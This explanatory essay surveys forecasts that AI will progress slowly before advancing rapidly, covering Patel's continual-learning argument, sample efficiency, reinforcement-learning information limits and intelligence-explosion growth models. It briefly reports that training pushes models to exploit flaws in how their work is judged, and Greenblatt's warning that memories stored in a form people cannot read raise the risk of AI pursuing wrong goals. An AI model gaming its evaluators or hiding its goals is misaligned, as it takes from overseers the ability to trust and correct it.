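# Why some researchers expect slow AI gains soon and rapid advances later

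## What it means to expect slow progress first and rapid progress later

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring modest gains for several years, because it lacks abilities that ordinary workers have, and then to advance very fast once developers add those abilities. The fullest statement of this view comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025 he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", using stock traders' terms for pessimistic and optimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has many definitions. The December essay uses it to mean AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, such as accounting or editing.

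Both essays are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their arguments depend on how these models learn and when they stop learning.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which has to predict each word or piece of a word from the ones before it. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 1/4 and about 0.11 if it was 9/10. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning in the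 process, since all of them help it predict the next word.

A model that predicts text well is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether the code passes its tests or the answer is right, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This method suits tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. According to Patel, by December 2025 a supply chain of companies was building environments where models could practice particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.

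The learning then normally stops. The company puts the finished weights on its servers, and every customer uses the same ones until the next version comes out. This is practical because one set of weights can serve millions of people cheaply, the company has tested that set, and more training on one customer's work can damage the model's existing abilities.

What a user tells the model goes into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can attend to in one session. Something like learning does happen within a session. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described drafting essays with a model passage by passage. Its early suggestions were bad, but they became good once the window contained Patel's rewritten paragraphs. The model lost this improvement when the session ended. Some products carry a written summary forward, but Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code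 would often reverse an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

An agent is a language model that takes many steps by itself toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. After each action, the result goes back into the context window and the model chooses the next action. An agent may build on a mistake for hours before anyone reads it, whereas people usually read a chatbot's reply straight away.

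### The three proposed bottlenecks

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use, like a new employee's improvement over the first months in a job. In his essays, Patel treats the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. He argues that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise.

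*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per example or per attempt. Language models need far more examples and attempts than people do. This matters especially on the job, where a manager may correct a given mistake only once or twice.

*Reliability* is how consistently an agent completes a kind of task without a human having to step in. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors and no chance to repair them, finishes a chain of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Even *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast progress in the coming years, described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in hand-picked examples but unreliable in practice.

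### How one premise yields both halves

Patel's pessimism came partly from trying to use the models for work. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. One of the best models of the day could rewrite a transcript, but Patel still hired a person to do it because a person would learn what Patel liked.

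The December essay generalises the point with a story about a dinner. A biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that nobody has to build one training pipeline for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task. Most jobs consist of such tasks, which change from day to day.

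Simple arithmetic shows why this premise produces a slow phase and then a fast one. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job at negligible cost, and people still do the rest. Each person can then produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before. Output rises by a quarter when *s* is 0.2, doubles at 0.5, and rises tenfold at 0.9. At 1 the formula sets no limit, because output no longer depends on the number of people. If most of what workers do involves learning on the job, *s* stays low while models lack that ability, however good they are at other things, and jumps toward 1 when they acquire it.

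By the same arithmetic, if on-the-job learning matters in only a tenth of working hours, AI could raise output up to tenfold without it, and there would be no real slow phase. The argument therefore depends largely on how widespread the need for such learning is. Patel thought it was very widespread, and expected that if AI progress had stopped completely in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told Patel that even in that case white-collar tasks would be automated within five years.

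The case for rapid progress later is that a company can run many copies of one model and, in principle, merge what they learn, which people cannot do. Copies working as accountants, editors and consultants would all feed the same system, which would in effect learn every job at once. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It does not require a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Patel also thinks employers would adopt such workers quickly, since a new copy could read a firm's files in minutes and would come already vetted.

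Patel was uncertain about both the slow start and the rapid progress later. In the June essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, plausible as early as 2028. Patel also noted that the computing power behind leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, which cannot continue beyond this decade, so if AGI did not come by about 2030, the chance of it in any given year would fall. By December, Patel expected a less sudden explosion, with a first, weak form of continual learning within about a year, rivals copying it soon after, and another five to ten years before it reached human level. Each of the first thousand consultant agents would learn a great deal, but returns would diminish until the millionth learned very little.

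In reply to the June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that mass automation of office work needed further progress, but thought that for most useful tasks the main limit was something other than learning. In programming, for instance, he thought models were often just poor agents, or confused. If that is right, there is still reason to expect slow progress at first, but less reason to expect rapid progress later, because fixing one of several weaknesses would bring smaller gains. Patel partly conceded this in December, predicting that even with much better continual learning in 2030, other pieces would turn out to be missing.

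The other reply came from an *AI 2027* forecaster, who expected continual learning in 2028. In this view, AI only needs to be very good at writing code and running experiments to speed up AI research, even if it can't yet learn like a person. Researchers would then find an idea that seemed due in 2032 years earlier. Patel found this "super implausible" because a machine without a child's ability to learn would have to discover the method that researchers had failed to find for most of a century.

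### Three rival forecasts

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that rapid progress will come soon. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and each advance speeds up the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published in April 2025. Their median dates, which they thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after, were somewhat later.

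The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change throughout. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They separate the invention of methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025, but not through a sudden jump.

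Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company to automate all work, gave a third answer when they spoke to Patel in April 2025. Erdil expected AI to do everything a remote worker can do around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat sooner. Besiroglu reasoned that the computing power used in training had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and that roughly every three had brought one major new ability, such as fluent language. Perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were affordable, but several abilities were still missing. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued from revenue instead. If chip maker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would match the world's wage bill for remote work in seven or eight years, but growth that fast usually slows, and Erdil's median estimate was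 about 20 years.

After that, both expected explosive economic growth, which the interview took to mean more than 30% a year. Patel expected a similar pattern, but he thought rapid progress would begin once AI gained one particular ability. Erdil thought it needs more chips and more real-world data as well as more thinking, and that only an economy already largely automated could supply them.

| Forecast | Holders in 2025 | The next few years | Afterwards |
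|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then rapid | Patel | AI helps with many tasks but replaces few whole jobs | Rapid gains once models learn on the job and pool what they learn |
| Rapid soon | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI takes over programming, then AI research | Superhuman AI, with effects larger than those of the Industrial Revolution |
| Gradual throughout | Narayanan and Kapoor | Better models, slow adoption | Large changes over decades, without a jump |
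| Decades, then explosive growth | Erdil and Besiroglu | AI gains new abilities one by one | Economic growth above 30% a year, after broad automation |

### What counts as progress

People disagree about the pace of AI progress partly because they use "progress" to mean different things. It can mean higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. It can mean usefulness at work, or whether an employer can hand over part of a real job and get back something good enough to use. It can also mean economic effect, such as changes in revenue, wages, employment and output.

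Patel's December essay observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short forecasts had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long forecasts had predicted. Someone watching benchmarks and someone trying to replace a video editor could therefore both feel they were right. Erdil gave Patel one reason for the gap. People imagine that a travel agent's job is booking flights, but booking takes up only a small part of the agent's time, so an AI that can book flights leaves most of the job to be done. The gap had not closed by late 2026. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still could not do the job of Patel's video editor.

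A second gap lies between AI's usefulness and its economic effect, and Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its cause. In Erdil's rough estimate, remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, while the AI industry's revenue in early 2025 was in the low tens of billions, about a thousandth as much. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute much of such a gap to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it exists. Patel called that explanation "cope", a comforting excuse. Following a point by the researcher Steven Byrnes, Patel argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and that AI with the same abilities would too. Low revenue is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires knowing whether models could already do the work that firms were not giving them.

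Patel had revised the 2025 forecast by November 13, 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier that year the estimate for superintelligence would have been "at least the better part of a decade". Patel now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. The models still did not learn on the job as people do, but Patel had come to think that they could automate AI research without this ability.

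## Arguments from how language models learn

Researchers who argue that models cannot learn on the job point to where a model stores what a user tells it, how much data training takes, and how little a model learns from each attempt.

### How a model loses a lesson

Suppose an editor asks a model to tidy up an interview transcript, then corrects the result by telling the model to keep the jokes, cut the false starts, and never merge two answers. The next few pages come out better, but only while the corrections stay in the context window. Once the window fills up, a short summary replaces them. In Claude Code, this happened about every half hour when Patel described it in June 2025. The editor can write standing instructions, but these will cover only the rules the editor has noticed and can put into words.

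Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast compares teaching a language model to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. No notes would be good enough, because people learn the instrument by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel's human editors improved in a similar way. They noticed small things about what the audience liked and changed how they worked, without anyone designing exercises for them.

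The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, and Patel acknowledged that summaries work better in programming, where most of the important information is already text. It also likens the model to a beginner, which is a bit unfair. A professional saxophonist taking over from a colleague can learn a lot from a page of notes, and on many subjects a language model is closer to the professional.

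Greenblatt thought Patel's podcast chores were an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples) with some reinforcement learning would probably teach a model to do them, and the model could run the training itself. Companies hadn't yet made this an easy-to-use feature. If Greenblatt is right, models' trouble with transcript editing is due more to a missing product than to a limit of the technology.

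### Why companies do not simply keep training the model

The obvious remedy is to change the weights whenever a user corrects the model. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a new task can damage an old one. Its output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) give 2, the right answer for the old task. The new task requires the inputs (1, 0) to give 3. Training on the new task alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, since the second input is zero. The new task now works, but the old inputs give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would serve both tasks, but training reaches them only if it includes old examples along with the new ones. A real model has billions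 of weights and thousands of abilities that share them. Mixing in old material helps there too, but it makes every small update more expensive, and the company has to test the model again afterwards.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that DeepMind had hoped skill at one Atari video game would transfer to others, but training a system on one game usually made it worse at learning the next.

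In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) writes that reinforcement learning on language models is also fragile. It goes wrong if the attempts the model learns from come from a slightly outdated version of it, and even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can make a training run collapse. Millidge speculates that long pretraining tunes the weights so finely that changing them in almost any other direction does harm. A company that continuously trained its model on customer interactions would have to use similarly late and uneven data.

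The feedback is also scarce and noisy. A customer who says a show "drags in the middle" hasn't said which of several hundred cuts to change. A human editor can usually guess from knowing the show and the customer, but a training program has only the remark, or perhaps a thumbs-down. Some customers are also careless or wrong.

A company could run a separate, careful training job for each small task, as the AI researcher suggested to the biologist who had to recognise macrophages, but this can cost more than it saves. A training pipeline that costs *F* to build and saves *v* per use pays for itself after *F*/*v* uses. If collecting slides, labelling them, training a classifier and checking it costs $20,000, and the classifier saves $2 of a biologist's time per slide, it breaks even at 10,000 slides, all prepared in the same way. A hospital chain might reach that number, but a laboratory that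 changes its stain every few months will not, and a colleague can teach a new biologist the same thing in an afternoon. Patel reckons that workers do about a hundred things a day that depend on this sort of local knowledge.

The argument could fail if an AI system could build the pipeline itself. *F* might then fall from thousands of dollars to a few, and training for tiny tasks would become worth the cost. In June 2025, Patel imagined a model that turns a user's general feedback into practice problems with checkable answers and then rehearses them, but thought it sounded "really hard" and doubted that it would work for many kinds of task. However, building a pipeline is mostly programming, one of the things AI has improved at fastest, so this part of the argument is likely to become outdated soon.

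### What companies' spending suggests

Patel also drew conclusions from what AI companies buy. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes job listings at Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply training data. The firms were seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork, and management consultants to write template market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and scoring rules and explain their reasoning. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

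In the December 2025 essay, Patel argued that companies are wasting money by teaching models Excel in advance if the models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Patel also did not see the spending as a step toward automating AI research, since an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides. Patel concluded that the companies themselves expected their models to keep generalising poorly.

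The essay borrowed a comparison from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Engineers building expert systems, which peaked in the 1980s, interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge into programs as explicit rules. Millidge sees AI companies doing this again on a large scale, except that experts now supply worked examples and models learn to imitate them. As evidence, Millidge notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes the improvement almost entirely to more data, much of it aimed at the tasks people test. The need for so much effort suggested to Millidge that models still lacked "the critical core of learning", and it moved Millidge's own forecast slightly later.

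The comparison with expert systems is imperfect, because models generalise to some extent from examples, while an expert system could do nothing that its rules did not cover. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge was asked what technical obstacle might still be holding AI back in 2036. Millidge named a lasting failure to generalise and to learn continually, but considered it unlikely because reinforcement learning was already producing some generalisation.

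A commercial reply to Patel's dilemma is that even if a model could learn Excel on the job, teaching it once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel granted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company. By June 2026, Patel had also conceded that very wasteful training can still be profitable. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training, but an AI company can spread that cost over billions of sessions. Even so, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because they face problems far from the training data every day.

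The argument from spending is weaker than it looks because the spending may pay off quickly. A company that can earn back the cost of a training environment within a year should buy it even if it expects a human-like learner in three years. The purchases are therefore evidence against a human-like learner arriving within months, but little evidence about whether one will arrive by 2028 or 2030. The environments might even help produce one. In a comment on the December essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* suggested that practice in enough different environments could give agents a general ability to adapt to new situations, much as pretraining gave models common sense.

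### How much data people and models need

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake 16 hours a day is awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18, and so takes in roughly 200 million words.

*Motif 3* (August 2026) reports pretraining a model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (August 2026) reports using 23.5 trillion. These are about 60,000 and 120,000 times a young adult's total. Patel speaks of a gap "close to a million fold", which would require a training run of around 200 trillion tokens. That is within the tens to hundreds of trillions that Patel estimates for the leading companies' models, but the two published runs support a gap nearer a hundred thousand fold.

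Many people object that a newborn has the benefit of billions of years of evolution, while a language model begins with random weights. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold the results of any such training. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than Patel says, which strengthens the argument. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than one gigabyte. It cannot contain a trained brain, but it could contain a very good recipe for training one, which is roughly what Patel thinks evolution supplied.

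This answer deals with the objection, but it also implies that the missing method is fairly compact, because the recipe behind the human advantage fits in a gigabyte along with the instructions for the rest of the body. The method's size doesn't show how hard it is to find. But researchers might find a compact method all at once, which fits Patel's forecast of rapid advances later better than the forecast of slow gains soon.

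Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that counting these would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. That would shrink the gap with the two published runs to between a hundredfold and a couple of thousandfold. Patel replies that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that many deaf people take in much less language than 200 million words. His reply only weakens the objection, because someone who lacks one sense still gets an enormous amount of information from the others.

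A more technical objection appeals to size. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Patel tested this with the formula from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term would be zero, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Greater size alone therefore can't close a data gap of a factor of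 thousands. To close it, models of this type would have to learn in some different way, which the formula neither describes nor rules out.

Lifetime reading may be the wrong comparison for learning on the job, though, because an adult and a trained model both start a new job with a general education. Charlie O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the gap but says it is "measuring the wrong loop". Patel's best evidence is therefore about what happens after pretraining. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, but a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A programmer also doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new language.

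### How much a model can learn from pass or fail

Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts partly because each one carries so little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gets a problem right with probability *p*, then learning whether it passed supplies on average at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

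bits. At a success rate of 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 and the second is 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014, which makes about 0.08 bits. The model almost always fails, so one more failure tells it next to nothing. In pretraining, the model sees the right answer itself. If it had given that answer a probability of 1%, the answer supplies −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. Patel worked through this comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast website for answers that are one token long.

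| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that these two quantities measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise when the right answer appears, and the last column averages over successes and failures. If a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the right one, so the two methods must provide the same information, yet Patel's formulas don't include the number of possible answers. The objection is correct, but it makes little difference for language models, because a model's vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens and ruling out one leaves all the others open.

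Reinforcement learning works only on problems a model can already solve fairly often. Patel adds that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 probably takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Pass-or-fail rewards are nearly useless for most of that improvement. Developers therefore pretrain first, order the problems by difficulty, or have a system play against itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

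On real tasks, the model learns even less per token because it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text offers at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. The reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they got less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model would write a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour or two. A model that succeeds 1% of the time and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt gets about 0.000008 bits per token, several hundred thousand times less than in late pretraining.

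Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the information in pretraining is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Millidge builds on this point to reply that reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but all of them are about whether the model did the task. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes strong ones in as few as ten, which is nearly impossible in pretraining. As further support, Millidge notes that when developers train a model to copy its own successful attempts word for word, the model gets far more bits from the same text but improves less.

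Millidge still agrees with Patel that a few bits of information can change a model only slightly. They can improve a skill it nearly has, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Ord similarly expects reinforcement learning to give models depth in the chosen subjects without the breadth that came with pretraining. This would explain how a model could excel at competition mathematics and still be a poor video editor. People seem to learn from much more than the final outcome. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company, who has learned an enormous amount from the first one, but very little of it from whether that company succeeded or failed.

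### Ord's estimate for scaling up reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also tried to estimate how much more reinforcement learning companies would need for another large advance. Few figures were public, so Ord began with two graphs that OpenAI had released with its first reasoning model, o1. The graphs show scores on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students.

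1. A hundred times more computing while answering, which lets the model think for longer, raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
2. A hundred times more computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the slope, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. The later model o3 fitted the pattern, since a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%.
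3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier studies had found that a model needs about 1,000 times more computing while answering to match a gain of that size.
4. A thousand is three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so it would take six, or a million times more compute.

Companies could afford such increases only because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as xAI's charts suggested they were for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A million-fold increase from there would take a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips. In a November 2025 revision of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*,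 Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" before the cheap gains from this route ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that Ord had read slopes from a handful of points on graphs without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's revision had partly answered this by including a version of the o1 graphs with the relative amounts marked. Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. One published comparison, on much smaller runs, found that a better method more than doubled the slope. Doubling it would cut Ord's estimate from a million to a thousand, because it would halve the number of factors of ten.

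Results since then do not settle the matter. Reinforcement learning kept producing gains that Millidge found puzzling in July 2026, and by that autumn a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These may be the jump or two that Ord allowed for, or the result of new methods that improve faster with added compute. Companies do not publish the compute figures that would show which. Ord's calculations are best read as a warning about repeating the methods of 2024 on a larger scale, not as a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

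### Replies that treat the gap as one of degree

Greenblatt accepts that models learn inefficiently but denies that they learn in a fundamentally different way than people do. In Greenblatt's account, people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. This is reinforcement learning by someone who judges results well and learns quickly. Current models are worse at judging their own work, especially since training pushes them to exploit any flaw in the judgment, and they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt argues that both weaknesses are differences of degree and were shrinking.

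Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in mid-2025 expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. The brain estimate is rough because nobody knows how to convert the activity of neurons into computer operations. If it is even roughly right, a method that learned as well from each example as the best people do, and used no more computing than they do, would produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once on existing machines.

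Patel's prediction of a rapid phase has strong support, but Greenblatt cautions that learning a lot from each example might take a great deal of computing per example, which would slow the gains. Greenblatt also expected AI to compensate for poor sample efficiency for a long time with more data, practice environments and computing, and to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

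Kokotajlo compares a person with all of a model's copies together, rather than with a single copy. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies are doing that job and sending back data on what happens, together they collect the necessary experience in a tenth of the time a person would need. The system could also identify its weak points, build practice environments for them, and then train and release an improved version. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which such updates arrive every week and then every day, with a more elegant method coming later.

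Collective learning works when thousands of copies can do the same job at the same time and what one copy learns helps the others. Bookkeeping probably meets both conditions. Kokotajlo's own counterexample is winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel's examples raise a similar difficulty at a smaller scale, since ten thousand copies in other laboratories would learn little about how one particular laboratory stains its slides. Collective learning could therefore teach AI an occupation without teaching it about a particular employer, which is the part of the job that Patel stressed.

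In-context learning, the improvement a model shows within a session, may be enough for that part. Kokotajlo suggests that agents might get good enough at it to enter an unfamiliar workplace and work things out as they go, keeping notes in files. Greenblatt also thought it a plausible route to better continual learning, perhaps with memories stored in a numerical form that people couldn't read, but warned that storing them this way would greatly increase the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

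At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a worker takes in about 4 million words in a 2,000-hour working year. An agent would need either a context window that large and the ability to use all of it, or good judgment about what to write down. Steady engineering seems able to solve this problem for a job done mostly in documents and messages. It is much less clear that notes could capture an editor's feel for timing, so the saxophone comparison still mostly holds for that kind of skill.

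### Could a poor learner invent a better one?

Kokotajlo also roughly estimated that automated research could produce continual learning in one to three years, instead of the 5 to 15 it would take at the usual pace. Patel had called this kind of speedup implausible for a machine without a child's ability to learn.

An inefficient learner may still be able to design an efficient one, because designing an ability does not require having it. Engineers who cannot fly build aircraft. Evolution is an even closer example, since variation and selection produced the human ability to learn without evolution itself learning the way a child does. A slow and wasteful search can find an efficient learner if it can make enough attempts and measure which ones are better.

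The argument then depends on whether AI research allows that kind of search, and in November 2026 Patel argued that it does. AI companies care mainly about whether a new method works and much less about why, so persistence and the ability to combine known ideas matter a lot. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher in the field, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Progress can also be measured, and Patel's examples are a model's loss on text it has not seen and how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The second directly tests sample efficiency, so a machine that is not sample-efficient could still use it to check whether a new design was more so.

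Patel's 2025 claim was therefore too strong as a statement about what is possible, but a narrower worry remains. Methods that work in small, cheap experiments often fail at large scale, and a full training run takes months and is very expensive. Researchers therefore have to learn as much as possible from a few large runs, and models are bad at this kind of learning.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, argued in the September debate that a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times more productive. He said its weakest skills, including judgment and the ability to check itself, hold up the work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the first AI systems to match human researchers will also be uneven, needing more data to learn and generalising less well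 than humans, but thinking faster and running as many copies. It concludes that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

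## Models of growth that turns explosive

Most technologies help a little with their own improvement. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, but keeping up the pace of progress has taken more and more engineers, because they made the easy improvements first. Growth turns explosive only when each advance speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. AI might manage this by improving its own software, by pooling what many copies learn at work, or by enlarging the economy, which would leave more money to spend on AI.

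### AI that improves its own software

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers a company could run if AI could do every task in AI research as well as the people who do it now. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the hardware could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and Ord's guess of a million tokens for an hour or two of human work would put it near the bottom of that range.

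If software efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers. They will find the next improvement sooner, unless it is much harder to find. The quantity *r* measures this balance between more researchers and harder improvements. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of total research, so it multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*).
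2. The new research needed for a doubling is the difference between the totals before and after it. This also grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) from one doubling to the next.
3. The workforce is twice as large after each doubling.
4. Time is work divided by workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1.2, this factor is about 0.89. Each doubling is shorter than the last, and an infinite series of them would take only about 9.2 times as long as the first. When *r* is 0.7, the factor is about 1.35. Progress slows, and the tenth doubling takes more than 14 times as long as the first.

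Most of the debate is about whether *r* exceeds 1, but how far it exceeds 1 also matters. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress, and shows what has to happen before progress is ten times as fast.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time until then |
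|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | About 2,000 trillion-fold | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | A million-fold | 3.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | About 3,000-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | About 130-fold | 1.2 years |

Software cannot improve forever, so the third column matters as much as the last. Greenblatt compares AI with the brain, which learns with over 3,000 times less computing than a large training run. This suggests that a gain of about that size is physically possible, which is just enough if *r* is 1.4. If *r* is 1.2, AI software would have to become hundreds of times more efficient than the brain. Some estimates allow for that much improvement, but James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts one based on the Chinchilla formula. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), it implies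 that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

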